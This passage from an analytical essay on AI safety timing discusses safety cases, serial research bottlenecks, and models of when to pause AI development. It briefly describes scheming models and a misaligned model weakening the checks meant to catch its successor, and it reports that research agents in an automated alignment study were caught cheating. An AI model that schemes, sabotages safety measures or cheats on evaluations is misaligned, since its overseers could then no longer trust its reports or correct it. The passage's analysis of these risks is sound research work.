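The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because splitting an argument into smaller, better-supported steps lowers the calculated confidence even when it makes the argument more reliable. The components are also unlikely to be independent, since the same staff and budget may support both the monitoring and the shutdown. This dependence can raise the chance that all the components hold when all are needed, but it makes joint failure more likely when safeguards are meant to back one another up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes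 backup safeguards of this kind, in which human reviewers catch what automatic filters miss. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can deliver the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

Even 95% confidence in a complete case would leave a lot of risk. If a flawed case meant a 20% chance of catastrophe, the error term would be 5% × 20% = 1%. On Binder's figures, that equals all the risk humanity should accept, before counting any risk included in the case itself.

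*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) gives some idea of what checking can find. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case rests on the premise that, to cause severe harm, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation.

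The reviewers found little evidence for the premise about stealth, and they found a clear counterexample to it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. (Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.) An accident by a trusted company does not show that Gemini could have caused similar harm. But the flaw was in the theory behind the case, so more careful tests of the model's stealth would not have fixed it. It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used this case to decide on a release.

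If four person-months can uncover a problem this basic, the first rounds of checking may reduce model error quickly. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that pressure to release systems quickly reduces scrutiny, and that AI-written documents can look coherent when no human understands the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cautions that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, so a high figure does not by itself show that model error is low.

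Unlike the nitrogen in Konopinski's calculation, AI systems can also affect the checks on them. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a misaligned model already in use inside a company could weaken the safety measures meant to catch its successor. If a dangerous system can help to produce a flawed safety case, a flaw in the case is evidence that the system is dangerous, so h is higher than the risk one would have estimated without the case.

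Finally, a safety case describes one version of a system, and developers keep changing their systems. The reviewers point out that situational awareness, which Gemini supposedly lacked, makes a product more useful, so its developers have reason to add it. If a company keeps improving a system while reviewers study the old version, part of their work is out of date by the time they finish. Model error then falls more slowly than one would expect from the hours spent checking, and may not fall at all.

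## Research that has to be done in sequence

Reviewers cannot check a safety case until someone has written it, and nobody can write it until someone has tested the system. Such work is *serial*, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Work is *parallel* when people can do its parts at the same time, as when a hundred testers each check a different part of a program for faults. A *serial bottleneck* is a run of serial steps that more people or money cannot shorten.

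Project managers call the longest run of dependent tasks the *critical path*. Suppose a safety programme needs a theory (five years), then an experiment to test it (three years), then a technical standard based on the experiment (two years). Training inspectors takes four years and can happen at the same time. The critical path is ten years long. Every month saved on the experiment would shorten the programme by a month, but training the inspectors in half the time would not shorten it.

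Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed up a job. If a share s of the job must be done in sequence and N workers divide up the rest, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. Take a job that would occupy one researcher for 100 years, 20 of them on work that must be done in sequence. Ten researchers need 20 + 80/10 = 28 years, and a hundred need 20.8. No number of researchers can finish in less than 20. Under ordinary diminishing returns, a large enough budget can make up for lost years, but no budget can shorten these 20. A larger field could still do more parallel work in that time, which would make the result better but not earlier.

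### Soares's argument

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that some alignment research has to be done in sequence and that the time for it is running out. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these can be done in parallel, for example by 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run at the same time, but each takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for this work, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

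He was answering researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his view, such work usually contributes to the alignment research that can be done in parallel, which is not what is holding alignment back, and uses up time needed for the research that has to be done in sequence.

Soares thinks that many people can study the behaviour of existing systems in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial work. He doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such generations, 25 years seems fast to him.

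The argument conflicts with McAleese's view that a year of work is worth more when superintelligence is near. Soares accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that many talented people would join the field then. They could supply many researcher-years, but he expects only a few calendar years to remain.

One reader of the post objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that many engineers could work in parallel once a framework exists. If that is right, the length of the bottleneck depends on how many conceptual steps remain, which neither side can count.

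Another objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. A practical "craft" might be good enough for AI at about the human level, and that AI could then help develop the craft for stronger systems. This works only if the craft stays ahead of the systems it has to control. AI development may have serial parts of its own, in which case research that adds only to the parallel part would not bring the transition forward. Serial work can also be hard to recognise in advance, because researchers may need the results of parallel projects to find out which questions come first.

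In the toy model, two years make the difference between success and failure because the arrival date is known exactly. If human-level AI were instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years, the pieces of research that take 25 years would have a 50% chance of being finished first. Bringing every possible arrival date forward by two years would lower this to 46%. A single project that brings AI forward by a week would lower the chance by about 0.04 percentage points, which a modest contribution to safety could outweigh. Soares's argument is stronger for a whole industry, whose projects together may bring AI forward by years.

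### A chain of steps

A simple model shows what serial research does to the risk-reduction curve. Suppose preparation consists of k steps, each of which can begin only when the last is finished. Each takes m years on average, and the chance of finishing the current step in the coming year is always the same, however long people have already worked on it. The chance that the whole chain is complete after T years is

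F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/m) × [1 + T/m + (T/m)²/2! + … + (T/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The table compares two chains with the same average length of twenty years.

| Years of preparation | Five steps averaging four years | One step averaging twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 11% | 39% |
| 20 | 56% | 63% |
| 30 | 87% | 78% |
| 40 | 97% | 86% |

With a single step, the first year is the most useful and each later year adds less. With five steps, the chance of having finished follows an S-shaped curve. It is below one in 100,000 after the first year, and the yearly gain grows to a peak of almost five percentage points in year 16, then shrinks. The total time is also more predictable with five steps than with one, because a quick step will often offset a slow one, so the five steps are more likely to be complete after thirty or forty years.

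The value of another year depends on how many steps are already complete. If four of the five are done, the next year has a 22% chance of completing the last one. If risk has not fallen for a decade, the programme could be failing or one step from success, and funders can tell which only if they can recognise the intermediate results.

The forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks whether researchers can get around a bottleneck like this. The answer depends on why the steps take so long. If finding the right idea takes luck, ten teams with independent luck will find it ten times as fast on average. If they share each result immediately, they shorten a four-year step to about five months and the whole chain to two years. But if the step is an experiment that must run for four years, or if the same wrong assumption holds up every team, ten teams take as long as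 one. Funding rival approaches can therefore save time, provided the approaches really differ.

### Two good dates with a bad one between them

Suppose a chain of research takes exactly twenty years, and the transition's risk stays at 50% until the chain is complete and then drops to 10%. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and u is zero, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is 50% if the transition happens now, 49.5% if it happens after ten years and 88% if it happens after twenty.

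Going now and waiting for the result are both local optima. The ten-year delay is the worst of the three plans, because it exposes humanity to ten more years of background hazard for no benefit.

With these risks, going now and waiting twenty years are equally good at a hazard of ln(1.8)/20, or about 2.9% a year. Bostrom's average person faces a slightly lower hazard of 2.5%. This person's chance of living to the transition and surviving it is 50% if it happens now, 39% after ten years and 55% after twenty. Waiting only ten years therefore lowers the individual's chance by eleven percentage points, compared with half a point for humanity at the lower hazard assumed for it.

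A ten-year delay is bad in this example only because nothing else improves in the meantime. With an annual hazard of 0.1%, the delay breaks even if parallel work lowers the transition's risk from 50% to 49.5%, which seems a very modest requirement. With an annual hazard of 2.5%, the risk would have to fall to about 36%. A short delay also makes sense if people can extend it later, because it may be the first half of a worthwhile wait.

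The real length of a chain is uncertain. The next table uses the five random steps from the model, and the risk still falls from 50% to 10% when they are all complete. The third column gives the best result possible when a later date is fixed in advance. The last column gives the result if people can recognise when the chain is finished and begin the transition at that moment.

| Background hazard, λ | Go now | Best later date | Go when the chain is finished |
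|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 86% (45 years) | 88% |
| 1% | 50% | 63% (29 years) | 74% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 44% (20 years) | 56% |

A fixed date has to allow for bad luck in the research, so it wastes time if the research goes well. At a hazard of 2.5%, this waste makes going now better than choosing any later date, but waiting until the research is finished would be better still. Going immediately is best above a hazard of 1.9% if people must choose a date, and above 3.1% if they can commit to going when the research is finished.

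The average length of the research is not enough to choose a date, even when the hazard and both levels of risk are known. If the research is a single random step that takes twenty years on average, the person with a hazard of 2.5% should wait almost six years, which gives a 52% chance. If it consists of five steps that together take twenty years on average, the same person should go immediately rather than fix any later date.

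### Adding AI researchers

AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. That would enormously speed up work that can be divided among many researchers, but perhaps not work that has to be done in sequence. The longest training runs currently last three months or more, so twenty of them, each designed using the results of the last, would take at least five years. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model instead of training each new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues report that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold research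 back.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run more tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that research can speed up only as fast as whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them together.

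AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit on how much adding researchers helps. Copies also tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same period and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

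Tasks that only humans can do also limit research, even with unlimited computing power. In a model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the most that L human researchers can achieve is

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research goes at most a hundred times as fast as L people working alone. If nothing can make up for a missing task (σ near zero), the limit is ten times, the same as Amdahl's limit for a job that is 10% serial. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has a model that implies the same limit for a fixed research budget. In his model, the benefit of making AI still better at the tasks it already does shrinks as it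 improves, because the remaining human tasks take up more and more of the budget.

Neither formula includes the order of the tasks. In both, adding human researchers would raise the limit, but extra researchers would not help if everyone were waiting for the same experiment to end.

### What automated safety research has achieved

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic. AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score on three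 to five public tests. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours and could build on the other agents' results. A test the agents never saw showed whether the improvement carried over to new material. The experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human safety researchers, 28 in total, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

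Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor also caught some agents cheating, though none of the winning methods came from those attempts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore do useful safety work on a stronger one, at least when the audit used to guide the work is also used to evaluate the result.

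The agents also worked in sequence, since each attempt drew on earlier scores. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the improvement on one fault fell from 23% to 17% of what was possible, though they ran this comparison only once. The sequence went quickly because each step took about half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days, and that finding them reliably could take many long runs. They expect that safety might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test faults that have no benchmark, or whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

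### Steps that AI may not shorten

The study provides less evidence about the conceptual work Soares had in mind. The agents mostly chose methods that were already dominant in the literature, and 98% of their proposals for one fault used the same basic approach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible "Abstraction Barrier", in which AI trained mainly on human work cannot go beyond existing human concepts. The agents' behaviour fits this hypothesis but is weak support for it, because the task rewarded high scores rather than new ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents' winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In the behavioural audits, these methods did much better than the usual ones on one fault and worse on the other.

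Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected AI to find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because an AI can easily produce many ideas but must then tell the good ones from the bad.

Validation is especially hard in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Being wrong for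 decades did no serious harm in that case. But if developers wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may discover the mistake only by releasing it.

Bowkis and colleagues model automated alignment as a chain in which each generation of AI helps humans assess the next. The chain takes fewer years if the generations come faster, but its reliability depends on every assessment. If each of five assessments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake is 23%. Slower and more careful assessments could lower that figure, so some of the time AI saves may have to go into checking its work.

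Other delays come from institutions and the physical world. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that ethics and biosafety approvals take many months, and that training a scientist to work independently takes years. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. The legal and institutional safeguards they recommend can also take years to set up. An agency can shorten some of these delays by hiring more staff or reviewing applications in parallel, but a trial that follows patients for two years will take at least that long.

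Even so, AI could speed up the research a great deal. Suppose AI researchers complete four of the five steps in the model ten times as fast, while the fifth still takes four years on average. The whole chain then takes an average of 5.6 years instead of 20, and the chance of completing it within five years rises from 1% to 56%. Making the four fast steps instantaneous would raise that chance only to 71%. Because a chain with one slow step behaves much like a single step, the S-shape also nearly disappears, and short delays become useful again.

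The same AI researchers may also bring the transition closer. If the transition was 26 years away, the original chain had a 78% chance of being complete in time, but if automation makes the transition possible in three years, the faster chain has only a 29% chance. If developers held the system back until year ten, that chance would rise to 87%.

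## Preparation that improves as the technology comes closer

Holding back a finished system gives researchers more time and may also make that time more useful, because they can study the dangerous system itself instead of a weaker one. The rate of risk reduction, r, would then depend on how capable the available systems are as well as on how many people study them.

Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this stage, which he calls a "safety windfall". Researchers could build oversight into the actual model, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and perhaps use the model itself as a researcher. He expects the burst to be short because researchers will try the most promising measures first.

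### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's multiphase model has a first period, before a fully capable system exists, and then a pause of any length before the system is launched. The pause has up to four parts, each with its own rate of progress. The table shows two of the eight scenarios he works through, with the risk at the end of each phase if a launch today would carry a 50% risk.

| Phase | Five-year scenario | Risk at end | Ten-year scenario | Risk at end |
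|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before capability | 5 years at 5% a year | 39% | 10 years at 10% a year | 17% |
| Pause, first part | 0.3 years at 70% | 27% | 0.3 years at 70% | 12% |
| Pause, second part | 1 year at 25% | 20% | 1 year at 25% | 9% |
| Pause, third part | 5 years at 5% | 16% | 5 years at 10% | 5% |
| Pause, last part | no limit, at 2% | falls slowly | no limit, at 2% | falls slowly |

The first 1.3 years of a pause remove almost half of the risk that remains when the system arrives. In the five-year scenario, the five years before the system arrives remove less than a quarter of the original risk.

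Bostrom calculates the best pause for people now alive who discount the future at 3% a year, expect life after a success to be twice as good, and are mildly averse to gambling with their years of life. The next table gives his results for the same two scenarios. It lists launch dates, counted from today, first for an initial period of fixed length and then for one that those in charge can shorten.

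| Risk today | Best pause, five-year scenario | Launch (fixed → can shorten) | Best pause, ten-year scenario | Launch (fixed → can shorten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4 months | 5.8 → 1.3 years | 3.6 months | 10.3 → 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 → 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 11.0 → 4.1 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 → 7.2 years | 1.3 years | 11.3 → 8.0 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 10.0 → 10.0 years | 1.3 years | 11.3 → 9.5 years |

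Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which progress slows. The threshold rule for the exponential curve explains why. Leaving risk aversion aside, his assumptions give a λ of 5.5% and a u of about 28%. Waiting is then worthwhile while the risk is above 3% in the first part of the pause, 12% in the second, 37% in the third (at 5% a year) and 53% in the last. In the five-year scenario, a risk that starts at 50% has fallen to 20% by the end of the second part. That is above the 12% threshold for the second part but well below the 37% threshold for the third, so the best pause ends there.

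Speeding up the first period is best in most of the cases in the second table. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if that is possible, and hold it back for 1.3 years. With a risk of 80% or 95%, the best plan is to use all the time available before launch, because the risk is still too high to stop preparing earlier.

### What "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rests on

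Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards full capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. But he adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His numbers support a short pause at the end more firmly than speed at the beginning. The first months of a pause reduce risk so quickly that even impatient people should usually wait for them, while the case for speed depends on who is waiting. In every scenario with a first period, progress during it is the same speed as in the third part of the pause, so moving a year from one to the other doesn't change the risk at launch. The windfall also removes the same share of the remaining risk whenever the system arrives. If the plan already leaves 1.3 years for the pause, an early arrival therefore doesn't make a launch on a given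 date safer, and only lets people launch sooner at a risk they will accept.

In the ten-year scenario with a 50% risk, people launch after eleven years with a risk of about 10% if the first period is fixed, and after 4.1 years with a risk of about 19% if they can shorten it. For someone with a λ of 5.5%, avoiding seven years of waiting is worth nearly twice the risk, but it isn't for humanity, which has a hazard of 0.1% a year and a u of zero. At the same rates of progress, humanity should use all ten years of the first period and then pause for about thirteen more.

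The advice also assumes that someone will be able to pause when the system becomes available. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is now only a few months ahead. A pause that short may still provide most of the benefit. If the risk is 50% when the system becomes available, a six-month pause lowers it to 33% and a pause of 1.3 years lowers it to 26%. But moving fast and then not pausing would lose both the early research and the windfall.

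Conditions may also change during the pause. Near-capable systems could spread the means to make biological weapons or help to start a war. If the yearly risk of death doubles when the pause begins, the best pause in the ten-year scenario with a 50% initial risk shortens from a year to 3.6 months. In the five-year scenario, it stays at 1.3 years.

Testing is another reason to keep a pause flexible. Bostrom adds tests to the model, assuming that researchers initially consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, letting the launch depend on the results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In the ten-year scenario, it shortens the average pause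 slightly and leaves the risk at 9%. These tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, and better tests would be more useful.

### Slowing down without learning

In Bostrom's model, any catastrophe happens at launch. If danger instead builds up throughout development, the effect of slowing down depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how much is step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count the two separately, and Gan applies their accounting to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

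Let capability, F, rise from 0 to 1. The state risk h(F) is the monthly hazard of having a system of capability F in the world. The step risk k(F) is the hazard of each unit of further progress, so the danger of a single transition is now spread over many small steps. If t'(F) is the number of months that developers spend per unit of capability, and nobody does any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

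H = ∫h(F)t'(F)dF + ∫k(F)dF,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Speed appears only in the first integral, so slower development increases state risk, because people live longer with each dangerous system, but doesn't change step risk. Suppose development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with the cumulative hazard split equally between state risk and step risk. Doubling the length of every stage doubles the state risk and raises the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. Halving the length of every stage lowers the chance to 65%, and even instantaneous development would leave it at 50%.

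The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a company's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed, which stretches 18 months of development to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Most of the extra time falls in the early stages, when the systems are not yet very dangerous. Another rule, which makes researchers use an AI model from 21 months earlier, slows the late stages most and adds 16.8 points.

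This accounting assumes that monthly step risk is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly risk, perhaps because people had less time to notice a problem, slowing down alone would reduce the total step risk. Otherwise, when the danger comes from the technology itself, a slower pace makes development safer only if people use the extra time to learn or to protect themselves.

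### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan's full model adds that learning. It covers a short period near the end of AI development. The period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S),

where Ḟ is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. (Here λ is the total monthly hazard, including the danger from AI itself.) S starts at zero and grows as researchers work. Adding 0.69 to it halves both the state risk and the step risk from then on, so early knowledge protects against everything that follows.

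How fast S grows depends on the share of computing power that safety research receives. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Giving safety research all the computing power therefore multiplies its share by 20 but its rate of learning by only 2.74.

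The numbers come from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which tentatively proposes US regulations. The example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models that regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to 40%. His model therefore assumes the fall from 75% to 40%.

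Both percentages are judgements, and Gan says that none of the results in the scenario are estimates. In using the second percentage, he may also have attributed too much of the reduction in risk to research, because a safety-case regime might reduce risk mainly by stopping dangerous projects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but Gan notes that this argument does not provide a number.

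At the fitted productivity, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, the hazard still ahead (A) is 1.386, the monthly rate of learning (m) is 0.086, and the hazard of standing still (w) is about 0.002. A month's pause therefore has a net value of mA − w = 0.117 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

The value of pausing for a month falls as development continues and reaches zero just before month 16. About two thirds of the danger is still ahead at that point, because three quarters of it falls in the last three months. But the current system is by then so dangerous that keeping it for another month adds more hazard than the new knowledge removes. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, but this delays the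 point at which pausing stops helping by less than a month.

### A minimum learning time

Gan also asks how long it takes to meet a fixed limit on danger. He limits the monthly hazard from three companies together to about 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in a month. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final system would be 57 times this limit, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, so meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months.

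This limit resembles a serial bottleneck because the company can't shorten it by reallocating its computers, but it comes from diminishing returns rather than from research steps that must be done in order. The true minimum is longer, because a company that gives everything to safety research makes no progress towards the final system.

The ceiling on risk may also conflict with a deadline. Gan allows a delay of twelve months, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, so development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the minimum learning time is 34 months, and no policy can meet both limits. A government that promises both a maximum risk and a maximum delay therefore assumes that safety research is productive enough to meet them.

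### When to pause

Whether to pause early or late depends on two things the basic scenario leaves out. Safety research may become more productive as AI systems improve, and what researchers learn from weak systems may not apply fully to stronger ones. Gan compares twelve-month pauses that start at different dates. During each pause, the company moves its capability research budget to safety. Afterwards it follows the rest of its original path a year late. This takes a smaller share of its computers than originally planned, because it has more of them by then. The full-speed risk is 75% in every row.

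| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
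| Three times | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Pausing immediately to learn is best or nearly best unless later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. When both are true, delaying the pause until month 9.2 lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, a two-month delay lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

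Month 9.2 is about halfway through the original 18 months, but capability has covered only 18% of its range by then because progress is slow at first. Research at that stage is 22% more productive than at the start, and 14% more of what it produces survives to the end. Each month of the later pause therefore provides about 39% more protection against the final system. On the basic scenario's path, only about 6% of the total danger comes before that date. Even so, the gain is just three points.

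The loss of early knowledge affects the risk much more than the date does. It raises the risk after an immediate pause from 15% to about 30%, while choosing the best date lowers it by at most three percentage points. A little evidence suggests that some safety knowledge carries over, since the automated methods that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on somewhat larger models. But the change from an automated programmer to a system that outperforms every expert might be far greater.

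A ceiling on monthly risk can push the pause later still. With tripling productivity and fading knowledge, Gan finds that a ceiling of 0.15 a month permits only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Twelve months of research in an earlier pause would not protect people enough from the final systems, and a later pause would start after the hazard had exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted pause starts in month 13.5 and lowers the total risk by 43.2 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause, so a rule that limits the worst month can lead to a higher total risk.

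Gan also compares policies under ten assumptions about safety research. Pauses that move computing power to safety early lower the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The rule that makes researchers use an older AI model causes delay mainly near the end, and its effect ranges from lowering the probability by 36 points to raising it by 12. So if nobody knows how safety research works, an early pause is the safer choice, even though late delay is sometimes better.

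### Early and late spending on safety

Safety research also needs computing power when development continues. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how a company should spread this computing power over the same 18 months if a regulator wants to minimise the risk while limiting the services that customers lose. Gan finds that the company should give safety research the most computing power, relative to customers, at the beginning.

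In the basic scenario, the ratio of safety's share of the company's computers to the customers' share should fall by at least 10.5% a month whenever the company can freely adjust both. There are three reasons for this. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. A given share of the computers does more for customers later, when the company has more of them. And better AI models make each computer more useful to customers.

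Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so if customers keep a constant share and the ratio falls at the minimum rate, the computing power for safety research stays almost level. Spending early therefore means starting with a large safety programme that need not grow much afterwards.

If customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, early spending of this kind lowers the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying development. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%.

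Late spending would be better only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the period. Even that might not be enough, because a 3.16-fold rise offsets only the improvement in services from better models. A threefold rise, like the one in the comparison of pause dates, is too small to make late spending better at any point.

The conclusion depends on how Gan values customer services and models safety learning. He gives a unit of services the same weight at every date. In growth models such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, which favours more spending on safety later. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computers devoted to it, not on the number of computers. If learning from dedicated computing power instead grew with the square root of the total, the growth of computing power would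 no longer favour early spending, but the larger amount of danger still ahead at the start would still favour it.

### Pausing before or after the dangerous system exists

Gan's advice to learn first and Bostrom's advice to hurry and pause at the end seem to conflict partly because they mean different things by "early". Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already do all software engineering. His fitted rate of learning is 64% a year, close to the 70% that Bostrom expects in the first months after a fully capable system arrives. Both could agree that safety research will be slow for some years and fast near the end, and Gan's model does not cover the slow years.

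Bostrom and Gan disagree about how suddenly research improves. In Bostrom's scenarios, r rises 11- to 23-fold when the system arrives, far more than the threefold increase Gan tests. If the improvement is that large and comes only with the finished system, a pause before then is too early to benefit from most of it.

Gan and Bostrom also place the danger at different points. Gan's basic scenario assumes that the danger ends once the final system is complete, so pausing then would not reduce the risk. The danger might end there because that system, if still under control, can help align its successors. Bostrom sees the main danger in releasing the finished system, so the best time to pause is just before release. When Gan lets the danger continue after the 18 months, late delays become more useful in his model too.

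Even if Bostrom is right about both, his pause requires someone to keep a very dangerous system without releasing it. In his main scenarios, keeping it adds nothing to the ordinary risk of death. On Gan's full-speed path, the state risk of the final system alone is about 0.6 a month, which gives a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month. That figure is for a system in use, in a world where full-speed development is already very dangerous, so a system in a closed laboratory should carry much less risk.

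Bostrom's rates determine how much lower the hazard of waiting must be to justify a longer pause. Suppose the risk is 50% when the system becomes available, u is zero, and progress in the third part of the pause is 5% a year. In the first weeks, waiting is worthwhile as long as its total hazard is below 10% a month. That limit drops to 1.3% a month after 3.6 months and to 0.15% after 1.3 years. A company that could keep the hazard at 1% a month should therefore pause for about eleven months, while one with a hazard of 2% a month should end its pause after 3.6 months.

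## What safety records show about experience and advance preparation

Bostrom's expectation of a safety windfall from studying the real system is a guess, because nobody has built that system. Older technologies provide some evidence on whether experience with a technology makes it safer. Aircraft, rockets, reactors and steam boilers have decades of accident records, and researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement in safety came from using the technology and how much from other causes. The effect of preparing before any accident is harder to study, but biologists tried to prepare in this way for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

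### Airlines

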